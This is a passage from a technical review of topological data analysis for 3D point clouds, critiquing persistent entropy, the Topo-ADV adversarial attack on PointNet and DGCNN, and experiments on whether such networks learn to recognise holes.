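If 1,000 points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the loop is born almost at once and dies at r = 1. If one of those points is moved to the centre, its ball meets the others at r = 0.5, filling the hole and halving the loop's persistence. Moving one point would have the same effect if there were a million. Attacks that move only a few points can therefore change long-lived features considerably, even if they leave every handle intact.

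The usual remedy is to replace the distance to the nearest point with the distance to measure, which Turkeš and colleagues describe as the average distance to a number of neighbours. A place is then included at radius r if its average distance to, say, the ten nearest points is at most r. At the centre of the circle, one of those ten is the stray point, at distance 0, and the other nine are at distance 1. The average is 0.9, so the loop now lasts until r reaches 0.9 instead of 0.5.

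However, this also treats real details as outliers if they contain too few points. A thin chair rung traced by only eight points, for example, might not connect to the rest of the chair at small scales.

### Persistent entropy

A diagram can have hundreds of entries, so researchers often reduce it to one number. Persistent entropy is a common choice. Let ℓᵢ be the persistence of feature i, and L the sum over all features in one dimension. Then

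E = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = ℓᵢ / L

E is zero when there is only one feature and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n features last equally long. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) gives an example of five features with lifetimes of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8. Their entropy is 1.25 using natural logarithms, compared with 1.61 for five equal lifetimes. The component that never dies has no finite lifetime, so one has to drop it or assign it an arbitrary finite lifetime.

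The formula uses only each feature's share of the total persistence, so many short-lived features can outweigh one long-lived feature. If a cloud has one large loop with a persistence of 0.5 and 100 tiny loops with a persistence of 0.01 each, the tiny loops make up two thirds of the total.

| Loops in the cloud | Persistent entropy | Bottleneck distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 large, 100 tiny | 3.71 | 0 |
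| 100 tiny | 4.61 | 0.25 |
| 1 large, 50 tiny | 2.65 | 0.005 |
| 1 large | 0 | 0.005 |

Losing the large loop changes the entropy by 0.90, whereas losing half of the tiny loops changes it by 1.06. The bottleneck distance is 50 times larger for the first change than for the second. The entropy also rises when the only substantial hole disappears, which is confusing.

Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, describe the same weakness in general terms: adding or removing any number of tiny features can affect the entropy while barely changing the diagram in bottleneck distance. Atienza, Gonzalez Diaz and Soriano Trigueros (2018), in *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA*, proved a stability theorem for the entropy, but it applies only if the bottleneck distance is at most an eighth of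 the average lifetime. In the first row, the average lifetime is about 0.015, so the limit is about 0.0019. Even within the limit, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

One fix is to discard every feature below some threshold before computing the entropy. In the table, a threshold of 0.02 removes all the tiny loops. But the entropy is then 0 with the large loop and also 0 without it, because an empty diagram is usually assigned an entropy of 0.

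Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the lifetimes. If every lifetime shrinks to a tenth of its length, each one's share of the total stays the same, and so does the entropy. *The Topological Stability Index* (2026) contrasts entropy with its own variance-based measure on this point.

These weaknesses matter because Nampoothiry and colleagues count two clouds as topologically different if their persistent entropy differs in any of the three dimensions. By this test, moving one corner of the hexagon outwards by 0.01 changes its topology, because the component lifetimes are no longer all equal. But straightening the hexagon into a row of six points, each 1 from the next, leaves its topology unchanged, because the five finite component lifetimes are still 0.5 and a diagram with no loops has the same entropy as a diagram with one.

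## Topo-ADV, an attack that optimises topological change

Most attacks that move points change the persistence diagram only as a side effect. Topo-ADV, the attack that made PointNet label an airplane a piano, includes the diagram in its optimisation objective. Nampoothiry and colleagues, who posted it as a preprint in April 2026, hypothesise that networks rely on topological cues. If so, an attacker should be able to cause errors by deliberately changing an object's topology while its geometry still looks right.

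But the attack could also succeed through its geometric changes alone, so it matters how heavily Topo-ADV's objective weights topology relative to its other terms.

### The objective and the search

Topo-ADV minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 10 × L_cls + 0.001 × L_PH + 5 × L_geom

L_cls is the margin loss of an untargeted attack, and it stops falling once a wrong class leads by 0.05. L_PH is the topological loss. L_geom is meant to keep the shape looking the same, and adds up four penalties:

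- the Chamfer distance, in both directions and without squares
- the change in the surface normal at each point
- the change in curvature at each point
- the difference between each point's displacement and the average displacement of its 16 nearest neighbours, which encourages neighbours to move together

The search is a form of projected gradient descent with up to 300 steps. Each step works as follows:

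1. Compute the persistence diagrams of the current cloud and the three losses.
2. Move every point against the gradient, with a step size of 0.001 that decays over time.
3. Remove the part of each point's displacement that lies along the original surface normal.
4. Pull back any point that has moved more than 0.55 from its original position.

The search stops early once the classifier reliably mislabels the shape. Topo-ADV makes up to three attempts at each shape, one from the original cloud and two from random starting positions. This takes about 8 seconds per shape on a laptop.

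Topo-ADV slides points sideways, as SI-Adv does. SI-Adv estimates the normals again after every step, but Topo-ADV keeps the original normals, so each point stays in one flat plane for the whole attack. Small shifts leave a point close to the surface, but a point on a vase of radius 0.5 that slides 0.2 around the curve's tangent ends up about 0.04 off the surface.

The planes also restrict how the topology can change. Points on a flat tabletop can move apart to open a bare patch, or together to close a slot, but they cannot rise above the tabletop.

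### From a diagram to a gradient

To include the diagram in gradient descent, the attack must compute how each birth and death changes when a point moves. In an alpha complex, a loop dies when one particular triangle fills the last of it. The radius at death is the radius of the circle through the triangle's corners, so it depends on the positions of those three points. Births work in a similar way, so each feature gives a gradient to only a few points.

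The next step turns the diagram, which can have any number of entries, into a list of numbers of fixed length. A small network ψ takes the birth b and persistence p of each feature and outputs such a list. Topo-ADV multiplies each list by the feature's persistence, so that long-lived features count for more, and adds them all up:

φ(P) = Σ pᵢ ψ(bᵢ, pᵢ)

The divergence term then compares the result for the original cloud P with the result for the changed cloud P′:

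L_div = ‖ φ(P′) − φ(P) ‖²

According to Nampoothiry and colleagues, the L_div term pushes the changed cloud away from the original topology. As printed, it would pull the cloud towards that topology, because the attack minimises the total loss, L_div is added to that total, and L_div is smallest when the two diagrams give the same result. A minus sign may be missing from the paper, but the text doesn't make clear whether it is also missing from the program that produced the results.

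A second term acts on lifetimes directly. Let Sₖ be the sum of the 50 longest lifetimes in dimension k. Then

L_dir = ± ( 0.3 S₀ + S₁ + S₂ )

The weights are apparently 0.3 for components and 1 each for loops and cavities, although the labels in the paper are muddled. The attack starts in "destruction mode", with a plus sign, so minimising the loss shortens the longest lifetimes. After a short interval, whose length the paper doesn't give, it switches to "creation mode", where the sign is negative and the attack lengthens those lifetimes.

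The attack is meant to weaken the existing features and then build up different ones. But the formula doesn't favour new features over old ones, so the second phase may partly undo the first. The attack may also stop before it has created any new features if the label changes early.

### How little the topological loss weighs

The topological loss, L_div + L_dir, has a weight of 0.001 in the objective, compared with 10 for the classification loss. The losses have different units, so the weights alone don't determine how much each one matters. For L_dir, though, a limit is easy to work out.

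In a cloud that fits inside a sphere of radius 1, no finite lifetime exceeds 1. With 50 features in each dimension, L_dir can therefore be at most 0.3 × 50 + 50 + 50 = 115 in destruction mode, and realistic values are far lower. Removing all 150 features would reduce the objective by at most 0.115. Reducing the gap between the logits of "airplane" and "piano" by 0.0115 would lower the objective by the same amount, and the attack typically has to close a gap of several units.

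The push on individual points is also tiny. If a point determines the death of one long-lived loop, and the radius at death changes about as fast as the point moves, the gradient from L_dir at that point is about 0.001. With a step size of 0.001, the point moves by a millionth per step, or 0.0003 in 300 steps. Once the point has moved, the Chamfer penalty pulls it back with a gradient of 0.005 to 0.01, five to ten times as large.

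This calculation leaves out L_div, whose strength depends on the outputs of ψ. Nampoothiry and colleagues call ψ learnable, but they don't describe any training for it or give the range of its outputs. If those outputs are very large, L_div could have a real influence, but with the sign printed in the paper it would then discourage topological change.

Reading the code, which Nampoothiry and colleagues promised to release on acceptance of the paper, would answer both questions. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public code, revised version, replication or published reply.

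### Success and distortion

Topo-ADV fooled the networks on nearly every shape. Nampoothiry and colleagues compared it with ten other attacks on two datasets, using the curvature measure CSD and the uniformity measure, for both of which lower is better:

| Dataset and network | Success rate | CSD | Rank for CSD among eleven attacks | Uniformity | Best uniformity of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
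| ModelNet40, PointNet | 99.86% | 1.23 | third lowest | 0.012 | 0.288 |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 100% | 2.85 | second highest | 0.014 | 0.287 |
| ShapeNet Part, PointNet | 100% | 2.39 | fourth lowest | 0.016 | 0.187 |
| ShapeNet Part, DGCNN | 100% | 3.87 | highest | 0.015 | 0.187 |

On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, Topo-ADV had a 100% success rate against both networks. The Chamfer distance was 0.0037 for PointNet but 0.0396 for DGCNN, more than ten times as large. The paper describes both as low distortion.

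It also calls the curvature distortion moderate and mentions Topo-ADV's third place on PointNet, but it doesn't mention the DGCNN results. On ModelNet40, Topo-ADV's CSD for DGCNN is about 15 times that of HiT-ADV, the attack by Lou and colleagues.

That comparison even favours Topo-ADV, which needs a lead of only 0.05 in the logits. Lou and colleagues set HiT-ADV's confidence constant κ to 30, so its target is a lead of 30, and they found that a larger κ makes the changes easier to see.

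However, small differences in CSD between papers probably mean little. Lou and colleagues report a CSD of 1.71 for GeoA3 on PointNet, while Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) report 0.44 for the same attack, network and dataset in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*.

### Where the movement probably went

On ModelNet40, the paper also reports an L2 distance of 0.54, a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.23, which give a rough idea of how Topo-ADV moves the points. It doesn't specify which network these distances are for.

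If all 1,024 points moved equally far, an L2 norm of 0.54 would mean 0.017 each. The Chamfer distance, which Nampoothiry and colleagues define without squares and add up over both directions, would then be about 0.034. They report a fourteenth of that. The figures fit much better if about a dozen points moved roughly 0.15 each and the rest hardly moved. (They are presumably averages over many shapes, so this can't be exact.)

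Such a pattern would be unsurprising for PointNet, because only critical points have a gradient from the classification loss. Other attacks with no topological term have made PointNet misclassify point clouds by moving a few points.

It would also make the attack easier to see. The Hausdorff distance is 0.23, while evenly spread points on a surface of area 4 are about 0.06 apart. Nampoothiry and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they did not test this with human viewers.

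The claim that Topo-ADV distorts shapes less than CFG, a recent transfer attack, rests on a faulty comparison. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, report a Chamfer distance of 0.32, a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 and an L2 distance of 0.22 for CFG. These cannot all be in the units that Topo-ADV uses. A Hausdorff distance of 0.36 means that at least one point has moved 0.36 or more, so the L2 distance would also have to be at least 0.36, not 0.22. Pang and colleagues must have used other definitions or units, and the apparent improvement in Chamfer distance from 0.32 to 0.0024 is meaningless until someone recomputes both figures the same way. CFG also has a harder task, since its changed clouds have to fool networks the attacker cannot access.

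### The uniformity scores

Topo-ADV's best result by far is on uniformity. For PointNet on ModelNet40, its score is 24 times lower than HiT-ADV's, the best of the other ten attacks. Nampoothiry and colleagues take this to mean that Topo-ADV preserves the points' spacing extremely well.

The measure can't show that, because it leaves out the original cloud. A fair reading needs the original clouds' scores, which neither the Topo-ADV paper nor Lou and colleagues give. If the original clouds also score about 0.29, Topo-ADV would have had to make them 24 times more even, though nothing in its objective rewards even spacing.

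A difference in calculation is much more likely. The figures for the ten other attacks match, to the last digit, those that Lou and colleagues published two years earlier. Nampoothiry and colleagues seem to have copied these figures and computed only the ones for their own attack. They also left out the distance to neighbours, which Lou and colleagues report for every attack.

Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that uniformity scores near 0.29 are normal for ModelNet40 when calculated by Lou and colleagues' method. Tang and colleagues' attack encloses the object in a cage and bends the cage. They tested four variants on PointNet, and the curvature distortion differed by a factor of seven between the best and the worst, but the uniformity scores ranged only from 0.286 to 0.296.

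The difference between the published definitions can by itself produce a gap of about this size. The original measure, from *PU-GAN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), adds up the unevenness of the spacing over all points in each small ball, while the version by Wen and colleagues takes the average.

For 1,024 random points on a surface of area 4, with no attack and about 10 points expected in each ball, a rough calculation gives a score of about 0.2 with the sum and 0.02 with the average. The figures for the other attacks resemble 0.2, and those for Topo-ADV resemble 0.02. This doesn't prove that the sum is the error, since the size of the balls and the sampling method also matter. But the 24-fold improvement shouldn't count as evidence until someone scores all the attacks, and the original clouds, with the same program.

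### The ablation

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what they contribute. Nampoothiry and colleagues ran theirs on PointNet and ModelNet40 and reported only the success rates:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All losses, with restarts | 99.86% |
| All losses, without restarts | 99.47% |
| All losses, without restarts, 100 steps | 99.04% |
| Classification and topological losses | 99.09% |
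| Classification loss only | 99.19% |

With the classification loss alone, the attack already fooled PointNet on 99.19% of shapes. Adding the topological loss reduced this slightly, to 99.09%. ModelNet40 has 2,468 test shapes, so the difference is two or three shapes, which could easily be chance.

The rate rises to 99.86% only when the geometric penalties are also added. This is odd, because penalising changes to the shape normally makes an attack harder. The paper does not explain the result. The penalties may improve the search, or the topological loss may help only in combination with them.

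The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to remove only the topological loss, but the table does not include that version.

Even that test would need a harder setting. When every version succeeds on more than 99% of shapes, there is less than one percentage point in which any loss could show an effect. A smaller budget would leave more room, but Nampoothiry and colleagues only tried larger ones:

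| Budget ε | Success rate | CSD | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99.86% | 1.233 | 0.0121 |
| 0.75 | 99.90% | 1.230 | 0.0121 |
| 1.0 | 99.95% | 1.232 | 0.0121 |

A budget of 0.55 lets every point move more than a quarter of the way across the sphere. Raising the budget to 0.75 or 1.0 changes almost nothing, so it was probably hardly limiting the attack at 0.55. The paper concludes that the attack "remains highly effective even under small perturbation budgets", but its smallest budget is more than three times the 0.16 that SI-Adv used.

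The paper describes its budget of 0.55 as the setting Lou and colleagues used. But their attack, HiT-ADV, limits movement with penalties, and neither their paper nor its supplement states a budget of 0.55. So the claim that all the attacks had identical budgets doesn't hold either.

The ablation doesn't show that PointNet ignores topology, because an attack that uses only the classification loss may also change loops and cavities, and PointNet may respond to those changes. Checking this would require comparing the persistence diagrams with and without the topological loss, but the paper reports no diagrams or entropies for the reduced versions.

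### The shift in entropy

The evidence that Topo-ADV changes topology comes from persistent entropy, which shifted on average by about 0.06 for components, −0.03 for loops and −1.49 for cavities. Nampoothiry and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly disrupts cavities.

In terms of equally long features, a fall of 1.49 is like going from 40 cavities to 9. A rise of 0.06 for components is like a 6% increase, and the change for loops is like a 3% decrease. (This assumes that the shift is the entropy after the attack minus the entropy before, which the paper doesn't spell out.)

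Almost any movement of the points passes the Topo-ADV paper's test for a different topology, so the test can't distinguish Topo-ADV from an attack without a topological loss or from random jitter, neither of which the paper measured.

The large shift for cavities is more interesting, but entropy can change more easily for cavities than for components. A cloud of 1,024 distinct points has exactly 1,023 finite component lifetimes before and after the attack, so their entropy can change only if the lifetimes become more even or less even. The number of cavities isn't fixed and is usually much smaller, so a few extra or missing cavities can change the entropy a lot.

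Most of those cavities probably have little to do with the inside of the object. The balls seal the surface only when they close its widest gap, typically at a radius of about 0.11 on a surface of area 4. By then they have filled the inside of any part less than about 0.2 thick, which includes most wings, table legs and chair seats. For many shapes, the diagram would therefore contain only brief cavities that depend on how the points happen to lie.

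Short-lived cavities can also appear or disappear without any real change in the shape. Points that all lie in one plane never enclose a cavity, because a path from anywhere outside the balls can lead straight away from the plane without meeting a ball. Slight roughness in the surface can create small pockets between the points, so almost any attack that roughens or smooths a surface could change the entropy for cavities.

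With a Hausdorff distance of 0.23, the stability theorem allows features with a persistence of up to 0.46 to disappear, so a substantial change is possible, but the entropy doesn't show whether it happened. The lifetimes of the longest cavities before and after the attack, or the bottleneck distance between the diagrams, would help show this.

### The best case for the hypothesis

The best argument for Nampoothiry and colleagues is that their results are consistent. On both ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, and against both PointNet and DGCNN, they report a large shift for cavities and very small shifts for components and loops. The two networks work very differently, since PointNet processes each point separately and DGCNN compares neighbouring points. If both make mistakes when the cavities change, perhaps both use something related to cavities. The four geometric penalties limit changes in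 position and curvature but not in cavities, so an attacker might well find a weakness there.

However, all four cases also use the same search, with the same penalties and flat planes. A search that always slides points sideways may change the cavities in a similar way whichever network it attacks. The paper gives only one average for each dimension, which doesn't show how closely the four cases agree or how much individual shapes vary.

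The weights are another reason to doubt that the topological loss drives the changes. Loops and cavities apparently have the same weight in the loss, so one would expect loops to respond as well, but their entropy hardly changed. However, a shift in the 50 longest loops might be hard to see among hundreds of others.

"The attack shows that PointNet relies on topology" could mean any of three things. The entropy results support only the claim that the cloud's persistence diagram changes during the attack. They don't show that this change causes the error, because there is no comparison with an equally strong attack that preserves the topology. They also don't show that a network's output follows topology when geometry varies.

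The divergence term as printed could provide the missing comparison. Minimising it with a much larger weight would keep the diagram close to the original while the attack still optimised for a different label. This version could be run alongside one with the opposite sign, using the same small budget and the same ψ, and the diagrams checked afterwards with the bottleneck distance. If the points moved equally far in both versions but PointNet made far fewer mistakes when the diagram stayed the same, that would be evidence for the hypothesis.

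## Whether point cloud networks learn to recognise holes

Topo-ADV's results do not establish whether a network's output follows topology when geometry varies. Researchers can test this without an attack by training networks on tasks in which the number of holes matters. It helps to know first whether the networks can detect holes at all.

### What PointNet can represent

In principle, PointNet can detect holes. Qi and colleagues proved that a large enough version can approximate any function f of clouds with a fixed number of points, provided that f is continuous in the Hausdorff distance. Roughly, this means that f has nearly the same value for any two clouds that are close enough together. For any tolerance τ, however small, there are then functions h and γ such that

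| f(P) − γ( max h(x) ) | < τ for every cloud P

where the maximum runs over all the points x of P, separately for each feature.

The proof divides space into small cells and gives each cell its own feature, which is high only for points inside that cell. After max pooling, the features record which cells contain a point. The second network, γ, can then compute anything that depends on the occupied cells, including whether they form a ring. So although PointNet processes each point separately, it could detect a loop at this later stage.

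A regular grid would need many features to do this. PointNet has 1,024, enough for about ten cells along each side of a cube enclosing the unit sphere, so each cell would be 0.2 wide. Cells as narrow as the 0.05-wide slot between the two chair slats in the earlier example would take 64,000 features. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Qi and colleagues say that trained networks probe space in a much smarter way than a grid does.

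PointNet's approximation theorem covers only some measures of holes. One is the longest lifetime of a loop. By the stability theorem for persistent homology, this lifetime changes by at most 2ε if no point moves by more than ε, so it is continuous and PointNet can approximate it.

The number of holes in a point cloud can jump when the points move slightly. Suppose a C-shaped cloud has a gap between its two ends, and points less than 0.04 apart count as joined. Narrowing the gap from 0.041 to 0.039 raises the number of holes from 0 to 1, so no continuous function can reproduce the count exactly.

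This hardly matters for a classifier, because its score for "one hole" could rise smoothly as the longest lifetime goes from 0.1 to 0.2. It would then correctly classify every shape whose opening is clearly wide or clearly absent, and give intermediate scores only to the shapes in between.

### How pooling limits the measures of holes

The theorem by Qi and colleagues assumes that all clouds have the same number of points. Bueno (2021), in *Universal Approximation for Neural Nets on Sets*, dropped this assumption and showed that, across clouds of every size, PointNet can approximate exactly the functions that are uniformly continuous in the Hausdorff distance. This means that for any tolerance on the function's output, the same distance threshold works for all clouds. The diameter of a cloud is such a function, but its centre of mass is not.

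PointNet cannot accurately estimate every cloud's centre of mass because it takes a maximum over the points, which does not depend on how many share a position. Suppose one cloud has 999 points very close to 0 on a line and one point at 1, while another has one point at 0 and 999 very close to 1. The Hausdorff distance between the clouds is almost zero, so PointNet gives them almost the same output. But their centres of mass are near 0 and near 1, so PointNet's estimate is off by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. Bueno proved that PointNet has this problem with averages even if every cloud has the same number of points, as long as there are at least three. In numerical tests, Bueno's method for constructing such examples always produced errors at least as large as the theorem guarantees.

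The same limit prevents PointNet from computing lifetimes based on the distance to measure, which averages over nearby points. For example, suppose two clouds of 1,000 points each have nearly all their points on a circle of radius 1, but the first has one point at the centre and the second has 30 close together there. When the average is over the 30 nearest points, the loop lasts until a radius of about 0.97 in the first cloud but only about 0.5 in the second. These clouds are also almost identical in Hausdorff distance, so PointNet cannot give the right value for both.

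Replacing the maximum with an average creates the opposite problem. In *On the Representation Power of Set Pooling Networks*, Bueno and Hylton (2021) compare PointNet with an averaging version of Deep Sets, another early network for unordered sets. They prove that if clouds can be arbitrarily large, the only functions both networks can approximate are constants.

For any two clouds A and B, we can build a third cloud from a huge number of points packed around the points of A, plus a single copy of B. The average over this cloud is almost the same as the average over A, because B makes up a tiny share of the points. The maximum is almost the same as the maximum over A and B together, because a maximum ignores repetition. A function that both networks can approximate must therefore have the same value for A as for A and B together. Swapping A and B shows that it also has the same value for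 B as for A and B together, so the function has the same value for all clouds.

An averaging network therefore cannot approximate the ordinary lifetime of a loop for point clouds of every size, because one stray point among a million can halve that lifetime while barely changing an average.

Newer designs can represent much more. In *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality*, Yao, Levin and Díaz (2026) consider functions that accept clouds of any size and whose values stay the same when the cloud rotates. They measure the distance between two clouds by matching up their points, rotating one cloud to fit the other as well as possible, and taking the root-mean-square displacement. They find that several existing networks for sets, graphs and point clouds are discontinuous or cannot approximate every continuous function in such settings.

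Yao and colleagues propose a network for point clouds that computes the inner products of all pairs of points, which do not change under rotation, and passes them to a graph network. They prove that it can approximate every continuous rotation-invariant function, as long as the clouds stay within a fixed radius. The network takes a lot of computation, since 1,024 points have about a million inner products. The theorem does not cover the ordinary lifetime of a loop, which is not continuous in the distance they use between clouds, again because of stray points. It does cover quantities that average over a fixed share of the points, such as the distance to measure.

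*A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds* (2026) presents another network that can distinguish any two clouds that differ by more than a rigid motion. All these theorems concern what a network could compute with suitable parameters, not whether training finds those parameters.

### A hole-counting test

Turkeš and colleagues trained PointNet to count holes, meaning loops, in point clouds. They chose 20 shapes in two and three dimensions, four each with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 holes, and drew 50 clouds of 1,000 points from each shape. They trained on 80% of the 1,000 clouds and tested on the rest, both unchanged and after several kinds of distortion.

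For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a standard non-neural classifier, on persistence features. One version used only the ten longest loop lifetimes. For the other, they also tried more detailed summaries of the persistence diagram and tuned the settings. Both versions used the distance to measure with 30 neighbours.

These are the average accuracies over three runs. Guessing would give 20%.

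| Change to the test clouds | PointNet | Persistence features, tuned | Ten longest lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Shift of up to 1 in each direction | 20% | 100% | 94% |
| Rotation of up to 20° | 74% | 100% | 94% |
| Stretching or shrinking by up to 20% along one axis | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| Shearing by a factor of up to 0.2 | 87% | 100% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 94% |
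| Up to 10% of points replaced by outliers | 55% | 93% | 82% |

Shifting, rotating, stretching or shearing a shape does not change how many holes it has. But PointNet did no better than guessing when shapes were shifted, so it must have learned something tied to their position.

The result for Gaussian noise supports this. Noise can fill a hole or open a new one, whereas a shift cannot, so a network that counted holes should be less accurate under noise than under shifts. PointNet was more accurate under noise, where it made no errors.

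The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because PointNet's results varied a lot between runs. They ranged, for instance, from 57% to 86% after rotation and from 70% to 98% after stretching, but all three runs were between 17% and 23% after a shift.

In the outlier test, a random point can land inside a hole, but the correct label is still the number of holes in the original shape. This test favours the persistence features because the distance to measure reduces the effect of outliers. PointNet also did badly when Ren and colleagues scattered stray points around ordinary objects, so its 55% probably has little to do with holes in particular.

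### Why the test does not settle the matter

In PointNet's defence, nothing in its training encouraged it to ignore position. Turkeš and colleagues deliberately left out the random rotations and jitter that Qi and colleagues used, so that all the methods had the same training data. Every training cloud of a given shape had the same position and orientation. A network could score perfectly on such data by learning, for example, that points in one region mean "four holes".

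The worst result is also the easiest to fix, because centring each cloud before classification, as most work on ModelNet40 does, would undo any shift. But centring does not undo a rotation, and ordinary object classifiers are sensitive to rotation too.

Persistence features, by contrast, depend only on the distances between points, so a shift or rotation cannot change them. Their scores therefore stayed steady in those two tests without the classifier having to learn this stability. But stability is not enough for counting holes. Turkeš and colleagues also trained a support vector machine directly on the distances between 100 points from each cloud. Shifts and rotations did not affect its accuracy, which was only 67%.

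A more serious weakness is that the same 20 shapes appear in both training and testing. PointNet could score 100% by recognising each shape and recalling its label, without detecting holes. Holding back one of the four shapes for each number of holes and using it only for testing would prevent this. Turkeš and colleagues did not report such a test for holes.

They did run something close to it for convexity. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a full disc is convex and a crescent is not. One set of clouds came from eight regular shapes, such as a square, a circle and non-convex variants of them. The other came from 480 random shapes. In each test they trained on 400 clouds and tested on 80:

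| Training shapes | Test shapes | PointNet | Persistence features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Regular | 100% | 100% |
| Random | Random | 57% | 85% |
| Regular | Random | 52% | 78% |
| Random | Regular | 54% | 96% |

PointNet scored 100% when it was tested on the shapes it had trained on, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when it was tested on other shapes. This makes it more likely that PointNet also memorised the shapes in the hole-counting test.

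But PointNet also failed to learn convexity, which is a geometric property, so its failure to count holes may come from the small training set rather than from a special difficulty with topology. The hole-counting test had 800 training clouds from just 20 shapes, whereas ModelNet40 has over 9,800 training shapes.

Other networks are trained to predict persistence features. RipsNet, by de Surrel and colleagues, estimates a summary of a cloud's persistence diagram from the cloud's coordinates. Turkeš and colleagues also mention networks similar to PointNet that other researchers have used to estimate the number of holes.

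This kind of work shows that a network can extract information about holes when its training task requires it. Training on labels such as "chair" and "piano" requires it only where holes help to separate the classes, and the overall shape is usually enough to separate them.

### Adding persistence diagrams to the input

If a classifier already made full use of an object's loops and cavities, adding information about them to its input should not help. Kudeshia and Poovvancheri tested this on ModelNet40 in February 2026. They gave three kinds of graph network the coordinates of each point cloud, then added its persistence diagrams for loops and cavities through two extra branches. They used either all the features in the diagrams or only those chosen by TopoGAT, a network they trained to pick out the significant ones.

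| Input | Graph convolutional network | Graph attention network | Graph isomorphism network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 80.91% | 82.18% | 68.23% |
| With all persistence features | 82.01% | 83.77% | 69.31% |
| With selected persistence features | 84.98% | 87.14% | 69.87% |

The graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring point, gained almost five percentage points in accuracy, classifying about 122 more test objects correctly. A persistence diagram is calculated from the same coordinates and contains no new information, so the improvement suggests that the network had not extracted everything useful from the coordinates. If so, this is evidence against the idea that such networks already rely heavily on topology.

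However, the baseline is weak. Without any persistence features, PointNet (89.2%) and DGCNN (92.9%) score higher than the best result in the table. A stronger network may already get the same information from the coordinates, or may not benefit from it. Kudeshia and Poovvancheri acknowledge that they tested only basic graph networks.

The baseline also varies a great deal. For the graph isomorphism network, it is 68.23% in this comparison but 82.49% in another that represents the diagrams differently. Adding selected features there raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Each setting has only one reported figure, without the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a small gain is chance.

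Another problem is that TopoGAT's feature selection depends partly on a classifier's estimate of what the object is. TopoGAT uses this estimate to help set a persistence threshold for each cloud, so it can keep more loops for an object classified as a bookshelf than for one classified as a bottle. The selected features can therefore carry information about the classifier's prediction, and part of the final network's gain may come from that extra prediction. Using all the features avoids this, but it raises the graph attention network's accuracy by only 1.6 points, or about 39 objects.

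The extra branches also make the network larger. A fair comparison would keep the branches but feed them diagrams from other objects chosen at random. If accuracy still rose, the improvement would have come from the larger network.

Even a real improvement might not come from topology, since diagrams also record the sizes of openings and the spacing of points. Kudeshia and Poovvancheri's results on ShapeNet offer a hint. The task was to mark the parts of each object, and they scored the overlap between the predicted and true parts, with 100% being a perfect match.

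With selected features, the average overlap rose by 3.9 percentage points for the graph attention network and 2.8 for the graph convolutional network. Mugs, which usually have a loop through the handle, gained 3.5 and 3.8 points. Guitars gained the most in the attention network (5.8 points). In the convolutional network, the largest gains were for motorbikes (5.1) and knives (4.8). Guitars and knives rarely have a large loop, so at least for these objects, the diagrams probably helped in some way other than by capturing large loops.

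### Training on topology without coordinates

Geometry complicates all of these experiments because a network given coordinates can often find the right label from the shape alone. MANTRA, a dataset of triangulated surfaces and their three-dimensional counterparts, removes this possibility by listing which corners form each triangle but not where the corners are. One task is to identify the topological type, such as a sphere or a torus (the surface of a ring).

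In *No Triangulation Without Representation*, Schmidt, Carrasco and colleagues (2026) point out that the original MANTRA was poorly suited to this task. Only four types of surface had labels, which left 80% of surfaces unlabelled. In three dimensions, more than 99.5% of examples had the same label, so a network could do very well by always giving that label. They built a balanced version with 22 types of surface and 2,500 examples of each.

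Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, did best and classified 96.9% of the test surfaces correctly. Simpler graph networks reached 90% to 92%. Two networks designed for triangulations did worse, with 88% and 71%, which contradicts earlier results on MANTRA.

Schmidt and colleagues then refined the test surfaces. In the simplest refinement, they put a new corner inside a triangle and joined it to the three existing corners, which splits the triangle into three. This leaves the topology of the surface unchanged.

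Refinement also does not change the Euler characteristic, which is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles. The surface of a triangular pyramid has 4 corners, 6 edges and 4 triangles, which gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Splitting one triangle into three gives 5 − 9 + 6 = 2. Some different surfaces share the same value, so a rule based on this number alone is right only about 68% of the time, but refinement does not affect its accuracy.

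The training surfaces had at most 20 corners. When Schmidt and colleagues refined the test surfaces to 21 corners, every network did worse than the 68% rule. With further refinement, accuracy fell to about 5%, the level of guessing, even though the training data had included surfaces altered by similar splits. In three dimensions, networks that had scored 83% to 90% also fell to the level of guessing. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the networks seem to have learned patterns in how the triangles fit together, rather than the topology.

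This result does not transfer directly to point clouds. The input in MANTRA specifies which corners are connected but has no geometry, whereas a point cloud has geometry but no connections between points. Schmidt and colleagues did not test PointNet or DGCNN. Still, the MANTRA networks failed to learn topology even though the labels were purely topological and the input contained everything needed to work them out. A classifier trained on ModelNet40 has less need to learn topology, since the labels depend only loosely on it and are easier to predict from the coordinates.

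## Which geometric cues the networks respond to

If the networks learn little about holes, as those experiments suggest, their labels must come mostly from geometry. A network could rely on cues such as which way up an object is, where its parts are, or whether its surfaces are flat or curved. *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (Shen, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these cues in five networks. Newer networks work differently, and later experiments have changed some of the conclusions.

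### Dividing the score among regions

Shen and colleagues divide each cloud of 1,024 points into 32 regions by picking 32 well-spread points as centres and grouping every other point with its nearest centre. They then estimate how much each region adds to the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class.

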